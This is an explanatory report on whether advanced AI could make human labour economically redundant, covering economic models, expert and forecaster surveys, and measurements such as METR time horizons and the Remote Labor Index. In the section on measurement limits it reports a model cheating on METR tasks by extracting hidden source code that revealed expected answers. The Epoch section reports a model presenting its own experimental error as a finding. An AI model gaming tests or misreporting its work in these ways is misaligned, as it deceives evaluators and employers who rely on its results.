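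In Restrepo's end state, people and machines do the same work, and total output is the sum of what each produces. If a million people earn the £60 wage from the earlier example, they produce £60 million an hour. If the country also has 5 million units of computing power, each producing £12 an hour, the machines produce another £60 million, and a walkout by every worker would halve output. With 500 million units, the machines produce £6 billion an hour, and the same walkout would cut output by about 1%. The wage is £60 an hour in both cases, far more than most British workers earn now.

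Those workers would be well paid but would have almost no power. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but "In the AGI world, we would not be missed."

Their wages might not be safe either. Restrepo assumes that employers pay workers what their work contributes, which requires competition and courts that enforce contracts. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI companies could turn their wealth into overwhelming political power and change how income is divided. High wages would then depend on the goodwill of owners who no longer needed the workers.

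Wages can mislead in the other direction as well. In Korinek and Suh's model, they can collapse while people are still indispensable. Imagine two economies, each with five units of machinery per worker. In one, machines can do 90% of tasks, and in the other they can do all of them. Labour is no longer scarce in either, so the wage is the same and workers receive a sixth of income in both. Korinek and Suh's formula for output gives very different results if people stop working:

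| Share of workers who stop | Output lost if machines can do 90% of tasks | Output lost if machines can do every task |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8% | 8% |
| 90% | 36% | 15% |
| 99% | 86% | 17% |
| All | 100% | 17% |

Half the workforce could leave the first economy without doing much harm, because the others would move to the tasks that machines can't do. The losses grow quickly only when too few people remain to cover those tasks. A real strike would do more damage than the table suggests, since an accountant can't quickly become a nurse. But workers could keep their bargaining power after wages collapse and still find it very hard to use, because nearly everyone would have to strike.

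The power to stop the economy by refusing to work might belong to only a few people. In a version of the model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group can do the hardest tasks and earns more and more, while most workers earn no more than it would cost to use a machine instead. The skilled group might use its power to protect its own pay rather than everyone's right to vote.

Ajeya Cotra's measure, the share of output lost if all the people left, would show which of the two economies a country was in, but wages and the labour share would not. In Restrepo's end state, Cotra's measure equals the labour share, but both are close to zero by then.

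Restrepo's figures give a rough idea of how far off that is. He estimates the world's computing capacity at 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. Eight billion brains would then have at least 80,000 times the capacity of the world's computers. If replacing a person takes as much computing power as a brain has, computing capacity would have to double 23 to 30 times before it guaranteed a labour share below 1%. That would take 23 to 30 years at one doubling a year, or half as long at two doublings a year.

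This is a weak basis for a forecast. His figure for existing computers rests on an estimate for early 2023, and software may need far less power than a brain to do the same job. People would also lose most of their bargaining power well before the labour share reached 1%.

### Which kinds of human work could last

Daniel Susskind, an economist at King's College London, expects some work to remain for people even if machines are better at everything. In *What will remain for people to do*, he begins with comparative advantage, the idea that each party should do the work for which it gives up the least. If Lionel Messi were also the world's fastest knitter, he should still play football and leave the knitting to someone slower, because every hour he spent knitting would cost him a fortune in lost earnings. In the same way, it could make sense to use machines where they are most valuable and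 leave the rest to people.

The argument works best while machines are scarce. Restrepo shows why it fails for work that the economy can't grow without. If people did all the farming and machines did everything else, the supply of food would stay fixed as the rest of the economy grew. Food would become so expensive that it would become profitable to use machines on farms too. He compares this to trade between a very large country and a small one, in which the large country ends up making both goods.

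Comparative advantage also doesn't determine how much a job pays. In one of Susskind's own earlier models, workers crowd into a shrinking set of tasks and wages fall to zero. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on long before they reach zero. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that it may one day take less energy to run a robot than to feed and support a person, even for work in which people have a comparative advantage. He also expects people to learn fewer skills if they have to compete with AI, which would make them easier to replace. So comparative advantage could give people work indefinitely, but it can't guarantee them a living, let alone bargaining power.

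People have much more leverage when they do tasks that the rest of production depends on. Restrepo calls these tasks bottlenecks, and his examples include growing food, producing energy, maintaining infrastructure and policing. While only people can do such a task, its value rises as the production that depends on it grows. But that value also gives companies a strong reason to automate the task. In Restrepo's model, companies eventually automate every bottleneck, because he assumes that enough computing power can do any kind of work.

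The delay could still be long. Thompson and colleagues cite research on tasks that computer vision can already do, which found that people would remain worth employing for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. They also note that general-purpose processors improved by 52% a year in the decade to 2003 but by only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. But better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 by as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. A bottleneck is permanent only if machines can never do the task or society never lets them.

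Restrepo uses "supplementary" for work that the economy can grow without, such as hospitality, crafts and live performance. Some of this work may never be automated, because computing power may always have more valuable uses, such as mastering fusion energy. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls it only an "intriguing possibility". Supplementary jobs could last indefinitely and pay a decent wage, but a strike by the people who do them would be inconvenient without stopping economic growth.

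The same is true of much of the work that customers want a human to do. Susskind's best example is chess, which is more popular than ever even though computers have beaten the best players since 1997, because people want to watch other people play. Some customers may also want a teacher or a nurse who can feel what they are going through, and Susskind sees no progress towards machines that feel anything.

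He doubts that all of these preferences will last, because few people would insist on a human doctor if a machine were far better at saving their lives. Restrepo makes the same point about a parent with a sick child. Demand for human athletes and musicians looks permanent, since people pay for the human effort. Where people mainly want a result, such as a correct diagnosis, their preference for a human probably only delays automation.

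Susskind treats moral objections separately. Many people believe that a human, not a machine, should pass a prison sentence or decide to fire a weapon. Better machines will eventually remove this objection if it rests on humans making fewer mistakes. The objection could be permanent if people think it is wrong for a machine to judge a person, however well it does so, although Susskind expects that view to become harder to defend as machines improve.

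Korinek and Suh find that enough jobs of this kind, which they call "nostalgic", would keep labour scarce and wages rising even after machines could do everything. The political value of these jobs depends less on their number than on which ones society keeps for humans. A country that reserved the jobs of judges, officials and police officers for people would keep an important check on its government, even if those jobs were a tiny part of the economy. Millions of jobs for human waiters and musicians would support far more families but give citizens hardly any power over the state.

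## What expert surveys and forecasting panels predict

The dates in economic models of automation are mostly assumptions. Researchers have sought better estimates by surveying AI researchers, economists and experienced forecasters, whose answers range from a few years to more than a century. The answers vary partly because respondents disagree and partly because of how the questions are worded.

### AI researchers' dates

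AI Impacts, a research group, has run several large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. In 2016, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving by 2061. According to Grace and colleagues, that date was almost unchanged in the 2022 survey, at 2060, but moved thirteen years earlier in 2023, to 2047. The 2016 respondents put full automation of labour about 120 years away. Respondents put it at 2164 in 2022 and at 2116 in 2023.

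Respondents have put these near-identical milestones more than sixty years apart in every round. AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the questions, so a difference of opinion between the groups is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations besides people having answered about adoption. Respondents may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. They may also give later dates once they picture real jobs. Before the question on full automation, AI Impacts asked when machines could replace lorry drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and which job would be among the last to be automated. For the last to be automated, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, their own field.

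Even specialists in forecasting can misread AI Impacts' question about full automation of labour. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes full automation as requiring "economic deployment", although AI Impacts told respondents to ignore adoption.

The wording of the question affects the early dates much less. In 2023, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and full automation a 10% chance by 2037, a gap of ten years, compared with 69 years between the dates for a 50% chance. By these estimates, a government that wanted a 90% chance of finishing its reforms before full automation became feasible would have until about 2037.

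How the question is asked also affects the date. AI Impacts asked half its respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving, and the other half for the chance that it would arrive within a fixed period, such as 20 years. The first group's answers implied that HLMI was 17 years away, and the second group's implied 34. Nobody knows which question produces better forecasts, so the published date gives both equal weight.

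In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, the median respondent expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of these problems in September 2026. In the 2023 round, researchers had expected robots to be able to wire a new house ten years before AI could solve such a problem. They seem to have been wrong about the order as well as the date. The order matters because the economy will need people until machines can do the last essential jobs.

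### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 69 economists, who have the expertise on employment that AI researchers lack. The survey also included 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the public. It ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete.

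Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030:

- Slow: AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that would take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer and paralegal, and robots can help in any home or factory.

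In the scenarios, an ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now, whether or not anyone would use AI for it. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

Everyone then forecast the American economy, first taking all possibilities into account and then assuming each of the three scenarios in turn. Karger and colleagues combined the two groups of AI experts in most of their results. These are the median forecasts for 2050, overall and in the rapid scenario:

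| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual growth, rapid scenario | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, overall | 58.3% | 60% | 58.2% | 60% |
| Labour force participation, rapid scenario | 55% | 54% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth, overall | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
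| Wealth held by the richest tenth, rapid scenario | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

For comparison, economic growth has recently averaged about 2.4% a year, labor force participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the richest tenth of households held 71% of wealth in 2023.

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects 55% of adults to be working or looking for work in 2050. Economists expect participation to fall to 59.2% even in the slow scenario, mainly because the population is ageing, so AI would account for about four percentage points of the fall, or roughly 10 million people. In the faster scenario, workers would still receive 45% of national income, compared with about 55% now.

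Economists expected such modest effects mainly because they thought AI would spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, trade wars and an ageing workforce. Superforecasters seem to expect AI to spread even more slowly. In the rapid scenario, they thought generative AI would assist with 33% of working hours in 2050, compared with the economists' estimate of 62%.

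There is a lot of uncertainty around these medians. A summary of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) gives economists' 10th to 90th percentile range for labor force participation under the rapid scenario as 45.5% to 61%. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, they found about a 14% chance that participation would be below 45% in that scenario. Economists also gave the rapid scenario itself a 14% chance, so it adds about 2 percentage points to the overall chance of participation below 45%. Participation could also fall that low with slower progress, so the total is somewhat higher.

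The 55% figure may be too high for the scenario as written. Karger and colleagues suspect that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently. Respondents who departed from the scenario tended to assume faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics, so some may have been forecasting a world in which people still did most of the physical work.

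The sample is another weakness. Only about 3% of the experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than the full group of economists invited. Adjusting the results for experience and region made little difference, but Karger and colleagues could not adjust for the traits that make someone willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI.

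### Whether experts disagree about AI or about the economy

Two economists might disagree about employment in 2050 because they expect different things of AI, or because they expect the economy to respond differently to the same AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, had argued in 2025 that most disagreement was of the first kind. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they spread:

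total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

They then divided each part into individual economists' own uncertainty and the differences between economists. For participation in 2050, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 39.7% |
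| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.2% |

An example with invented numbers shows how the last figure can be so small. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 5% chance and another gives it 25%, and both think it would lower participation by four points. Their overall forecasts differ by only 0.8 points. If two economists agreed on the chance of rapid progress, their estimates of its effect could easily differ by ten points.

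However, the result depends on economists expecting rapid progress to have a modest effect. For someone who thinks rapid progress would put most people out of work, its likelihood matters a great deal. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which of those is more likely as disagreement about the economy.

For *The AI expectations gap* (2026), a study from Anthropic, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues surveyed American adults and the company's own staff. They found that 91% of staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Anthropic's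 staff and the public therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, whereas the economists disagreed mainly about its effects.

If Karger and colleagues are right about economists, more impressive AI systems alone will not convince them that AI will make human workers redundant. They would also need to see how quickly employers adopt AI and whether the people it displaces find other work.

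### A panel that forecasts every month

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, included a question about artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as a person. A system could therefore meet this definition even if it could do no physical work and most employers still found people cheaper.

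The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert put the chance at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by 80% gives rough overall chances of 20%, 40% and 60%, so the overall chance reaches 50% some years after 2050. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance and a median date of 2047.

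Forecasts about what a panel will agree on are easy to misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked members what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The average expert's answer was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that a predicted share of the panel is not the probability of the outcome. An expert who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid progress" expects it to be a minority view. The institute corrected its wording, according to an update posted under its *Introducing LEAP*.

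AI has already passed some of the panel's near-term forecasts and come close to others much sooner than expected. For example, the panel forecast METR's time horizon, which measures how long a software task AI can complete at a given success rate, based on the time the task takes a human expert. When the eighth wave opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the wave had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

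In an earlier survey wave, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after that survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The benchmark's questions change over time, so later scores could be lower. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd notes they passed $100 billion by July.

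Todd is on the panel and was more optimistic than most of its members. He predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030, but it had already reached 94% by September 2026. The panel has therefore been much too cautious about what AI can do. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on growth or employment by now.

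The experts have changed their long-term views only a little. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, they rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among those who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

### Metaculus on jobs

Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, covers American employment over a shorter period. The median forecast on the main page of its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is that, compared with 2025, employment will be 1% higher in 2027, 0.5% lower in 2030 and 4% lower in 2035. A Metaculus statistics page, with data from 5 December 2026, gives a smaller fall of 2.2% by 2035. The difference is small compared with the forecasters' uncertainty, since the middle half of their combined distribution runs from a fall of 11.3% to a rise of 4.5%.

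Some of those losses might happen even if AI stopped improving, so Metaculus also asked forecasters about that case. They expected employment to be 0.7% higher in 2035. Based on the December figures, further progress in AI would therefore reduce employment by about 3%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment growth of roughly 3% over the decade, and compared with that projection the loss is 5% to 7%.

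Forecasters expect the largest job losses in office work. By 2035, they expect about 10% fewer software developers and financial specialists, and 12% more nurses. They also expect the typical hourly wage to rise by 3%.

The forecasters' reasons for expecting slow change are mostly about how companies work. One of Metaculus's professional forecasters thinks that new companies built around AI will take several years to displace older ones. Jobs in photographic processing took five years to fall by half, even though digital cameras had made the work almost obsolete. Others note that a job can survive if one part of it still needs a person, and that cheaper services attract more customers. One forecaster expects those effects to protect jobs in 2030 but thinks that by 2035 AI will have improved too much for them to be enough.

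Another of the professionals, Ľuboš Saloky, expects a fall of about 11% by 2035 once people who have stopped looking for work are included, according to Metaculus. He argues that AI saves labour and mostly benefits the owners of capital. Several forecasters were unsure how governments would respond, and a protective law could keep people in jobs that machines could do.

By early December, only 61 people had forecast employment in 2035. Metaculus reports that events its forecasters consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, but that record comes mostly from questions about nearer events.

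### Company leaders' dates

Leaders of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI predict human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025). By comparison, the median LEAP expert's answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

These dates can't be compared directly with employment forecasts, because employers could take years to replace people with such systems. Karger and colleagues cite a 2025 suggestion by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. The median economist expected 6% in 2030 even in the rapid scenario. But even at 20% unemployment, four-fifths of workers would still have jobs, and the economy could still depend on them.

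People outside the companies sometimes give equally early dates. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* scores forecasts that volunteers made in 2025. Their median date for AI that is better than people at every mental task was 2030. People who volunteer for such surveys probably follow AI closely because they already expect it to matter soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that does research better than the best human teams as early as 2027.

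Company leaders have a mixed record. Todd finds that they were a little too optimistic over the past 18 months, while nearly everyone else was too pessimistic. He suggests that something they expected within six months would usually take six to eighteen months. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) finds that only one of five settled predictions by prominent figures in AI came true. The successful one was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The failures included Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete.

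Five predictions are too few to establish a success rate, especially since the site chose the "loudest" ones. The site also counts a prediction as a failure if it comes true a year late, while Todd treats it as nearly right. A year's error makes little difference to a reform that takes a decade. The forecast about radiologists is a more serious warning because it was about an occupation rather than a test score. Company leaders know about unreleased models, but they have products to sell and investors to impress.

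Forecasters' short-term accuracy doesn't yet show whose long-term forecasts are more reliable. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 predicted that year's progress about as accurately as those who expected it later. Both groups could predict the next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much those scores would affect the economy.

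### What a small forecast job loss implies

These panels are evidence against economic redundancy in the next decade or two. Companies have a strong incentive to stop paying people whose work adds almost nothing, so widespread redundancy would probably reduce employment or pay. But the economists expect most adults to remain in the labour force in 2050, even with very capable AI, and workers to receive almost half of national income. Some of their reasons, such as how slowly electricity spread, don't depend on AI stagnating.

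Economists' forecast of small job losses deserves more weight if they would be likely to see redundancy coming. Suppose someone initially gives redundancy a 20% chance by 2050. Suppose also that economists would forecast small losses 90% of the time if it were not coming and 60% of the time if it were, because they rely on history in both cases. Their forecast should then lower the chance to about 14%. If they would forecast small losses only 20% of the time when redundancy was coming, the forecast should lower the chance to about 5%.

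The panels' record of underestimating AI is a reason to choose the more cautious of these figures. Their employment forecasts could still be right if adoption is slow enough, as it has been so far. But those forecasts have been right only over a year or two, when AI could do much less than in the rapid scenario. Nobody has had time to test a twenty-year forecast about AI and jobs.

Employment is also an imperfect measure of how much an economy needs its people, since workers in Restrepo's model can be well paid even if output would barely fall without them. The labour force participation rate is a worse measure still, because it also counts people who are looking for work and can't find any. No survey has yet asked forecasters what share of output the economy would lose if everyone stopped working, although that would be the most direct forecast of economic redundancy.

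## What measurements of AI systems imply about cognitive work

Researchers can't yet check forecasts for 2050, but they can test today's AI systems, and they have done so with programming tasks, freelance commissions and office work. A few forecasters have used the results to put dates on their forecasts. The results seem to conflict. The best systems of 2026 can finish about half of the programming tasks that take an expert two working days, but they fail about five out of six freelance projects, and none has met one research group's standard for its own staff.

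### Measuring tasks by how long people take

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates the time horizons that LEAP's members tried to forecast. To measure how long most of the tasks take, METR pays specialists in software, machine learning and security to do them as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent, which is a model with tools for working through a task in many steps, then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve that shows how the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success.

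The curve has roughly this form, where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k)

In May 2026, METR put h at 16 hours or more for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a likely range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A 50% horizon of 16 hours and the model's 80% horizon of 3.1 hours imply that k is about 0.85, which would put the 99% horizon at about four minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them, so the four-minute figure is only a rough indication of how much the horizon depends on the reliability an employer needs.

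*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which introduced the measure, found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and that OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. By early 2026 the longest was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, according to *i underestimated ai capabilities again* (2026). In January, the METR researcher who wrote it had made forecasts for the whole year, and within weeks found them much too conservative.

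A 16-hour horizon describes performance on METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have answers that software can check, so it doesn't mean that AI can do any two days of office work. The human times come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced employee would. METR also found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Success also varies among METR's tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but of the tasks around that length, it succeeded at a third of them on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

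### Where the measurements run out

METR can no longer measure the best systems well, because only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's abilities, although progress looked roughly on trend.

Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

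A steady rate of doubling can also hide uneven progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Progress from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progress from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

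The horizon depends even more on how easily someone can check the work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is about 20 times longer on programming tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on typical internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's. If the horizon on METR's tasks were 16 hours, it would be about 320 hours on the easily checked tasks and between five and eight hours on the internal ones.

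*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) found a much bigger gap. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that the gap was growing, whereas Redwood Research saw little sign of that. Because Naam compared the companies' figures with extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, some of the gap may come from extending the trend too far. Either way, METR's horizons overstate what AI can do in a typical working day at these companies.

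AI is probably better at easily checked work because of how companies train it. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded when it succeeds, which works best when software can recognise success straight away. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's latest results, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. AI designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AI was also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

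### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025 for the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the company Scale AI. It consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, game development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $580 each. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered and count a project as automated only if the AI's version is at least as good.

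The best system at launch automated six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8%, or 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. A figure of 16.1% also circulates for the best result, but it does not match any whole number of projects. The July results do not include later models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

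The rise came partly from better models and partly from how the systems were run. In the July tests, each system could use more than 30 professional applications and work for up to 24 hours. Another agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The budget was $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, both far below the average price of the human work.

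Most of the results were still below professional quality. One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5 produced a much better design than earlier systems, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was misshapen.

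A client who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted it. An AI judge tested by the Center for AI Safety accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%. The AI judge ranked the systems in nearly the right order but could not reliably open and inspect the files. Companies that use AI to check AI's work could also accept too much of it and replace people too early.

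METR's method doesn't work on these projects, because AI was no less successful on the ones that took professionals longer. AI can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but it can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A forecast that AI will soon handle month-long programming tasks is therefore weak evidence about when it will be able to do the rest of a freelancer's work.

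### Office work at Epoch AI

Freelance projects come with a written brief and all the files, but employees usually have to find out more for themselves, so Epoch AI tested AI on its own staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks in the October round, which ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best systems, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch uses for its employees.

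*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models in November. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, but none of the six models met the full standard on any task.

These scores are far higher than 15.8%, but Epoch gives credit for partial success and the Remote Labor Index doesn't. If a piece of work has to meet 20 criteria and the AI has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. That figure would rise to 36% with a 95% chance per criterion, and to 82% with a 99% chance. Real criteria aren't independent, but the example shows how AI could improve for years without replacing anyone and then quite suddenly become good enough to do so.

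The mistakes were often errors of judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the failures as a finding about the models. An employer relying on that report would have needed someone who understood the experiment well enough to spot the error.

Epoch's scores may also understate progress. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. If each task that AI masters is removed from a test, AI can keep failing the test while doing more and more of the job.

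### Turning a speed-up into a date

The AI Futures Project uses measurements like these to estimate when a company will have an Automated Coder. It first relied on METR's time horizons. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, guessed in early 2026 that an Automated Coder would need an 80% horizon of about a year of human work, or roughly 2,000 hours. Reaching that from the 3.1 hours METR measured in May 2026 would take about 9.3 doublings. AI would reach it in mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, which is Kokotajlo's estimate of the recent pace, or in late 2031 at the older pace of seven months.

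The target horizon is the weakest part of this method. Kokotajlo previously set it at three years of work, but lowered it because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon, if any, would be long enough. They now give most weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

Their simple version assumes that the speed-up's excess over 1 doubles at a steady rate. If programmers now work u times as fast with AI, an Automated Coder requires a speed-up of U, and the excess doubles every d months, then

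months remaining = d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates in August 2026 were a current speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2 doublings. That is 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. Changing the inputs moves the date a lot:

| Current speed-up | Doubling time | Target | Months from August 2026 | Date |
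|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 | May 2029 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 8 months | 20 | 34 | June 2029 |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 | 16 | December 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 10 | 6 | Early 2027 |
| 1.2 | 8 months | 32 | 58 | June 2031 |

Most of these inputs are defensible. Anthropic's staff estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as fast, but people who build AI may well overrate it. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR considers too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The staff surveys imply that the excess doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues use about 3.5 months instead because of an unusually large jump in Anthropic's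 models, and Kokotajlo uses five months, partly in deference to other researchers.

A more careful experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), also found rapid improvement. People were randomly given either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and asked to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. But this was a single pilot task with an easily measured result. The experiment also compared two AI models, so it can't show how much faster people are with AI than without it.

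Kokotajlo found it reassuring that three methods, based on time horizons, speed-up and company revenue, gave nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasts would be, because Kokotajlo chose the inputs for all of them. The August dates also assume the fastest technically feasible progress, so they would be too early if governments or companies deliberately slowed AI down, as the group proposes in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

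### How the forecasts have moved

The forecasters' dates moved later during 2025 and much earlier in 2026.

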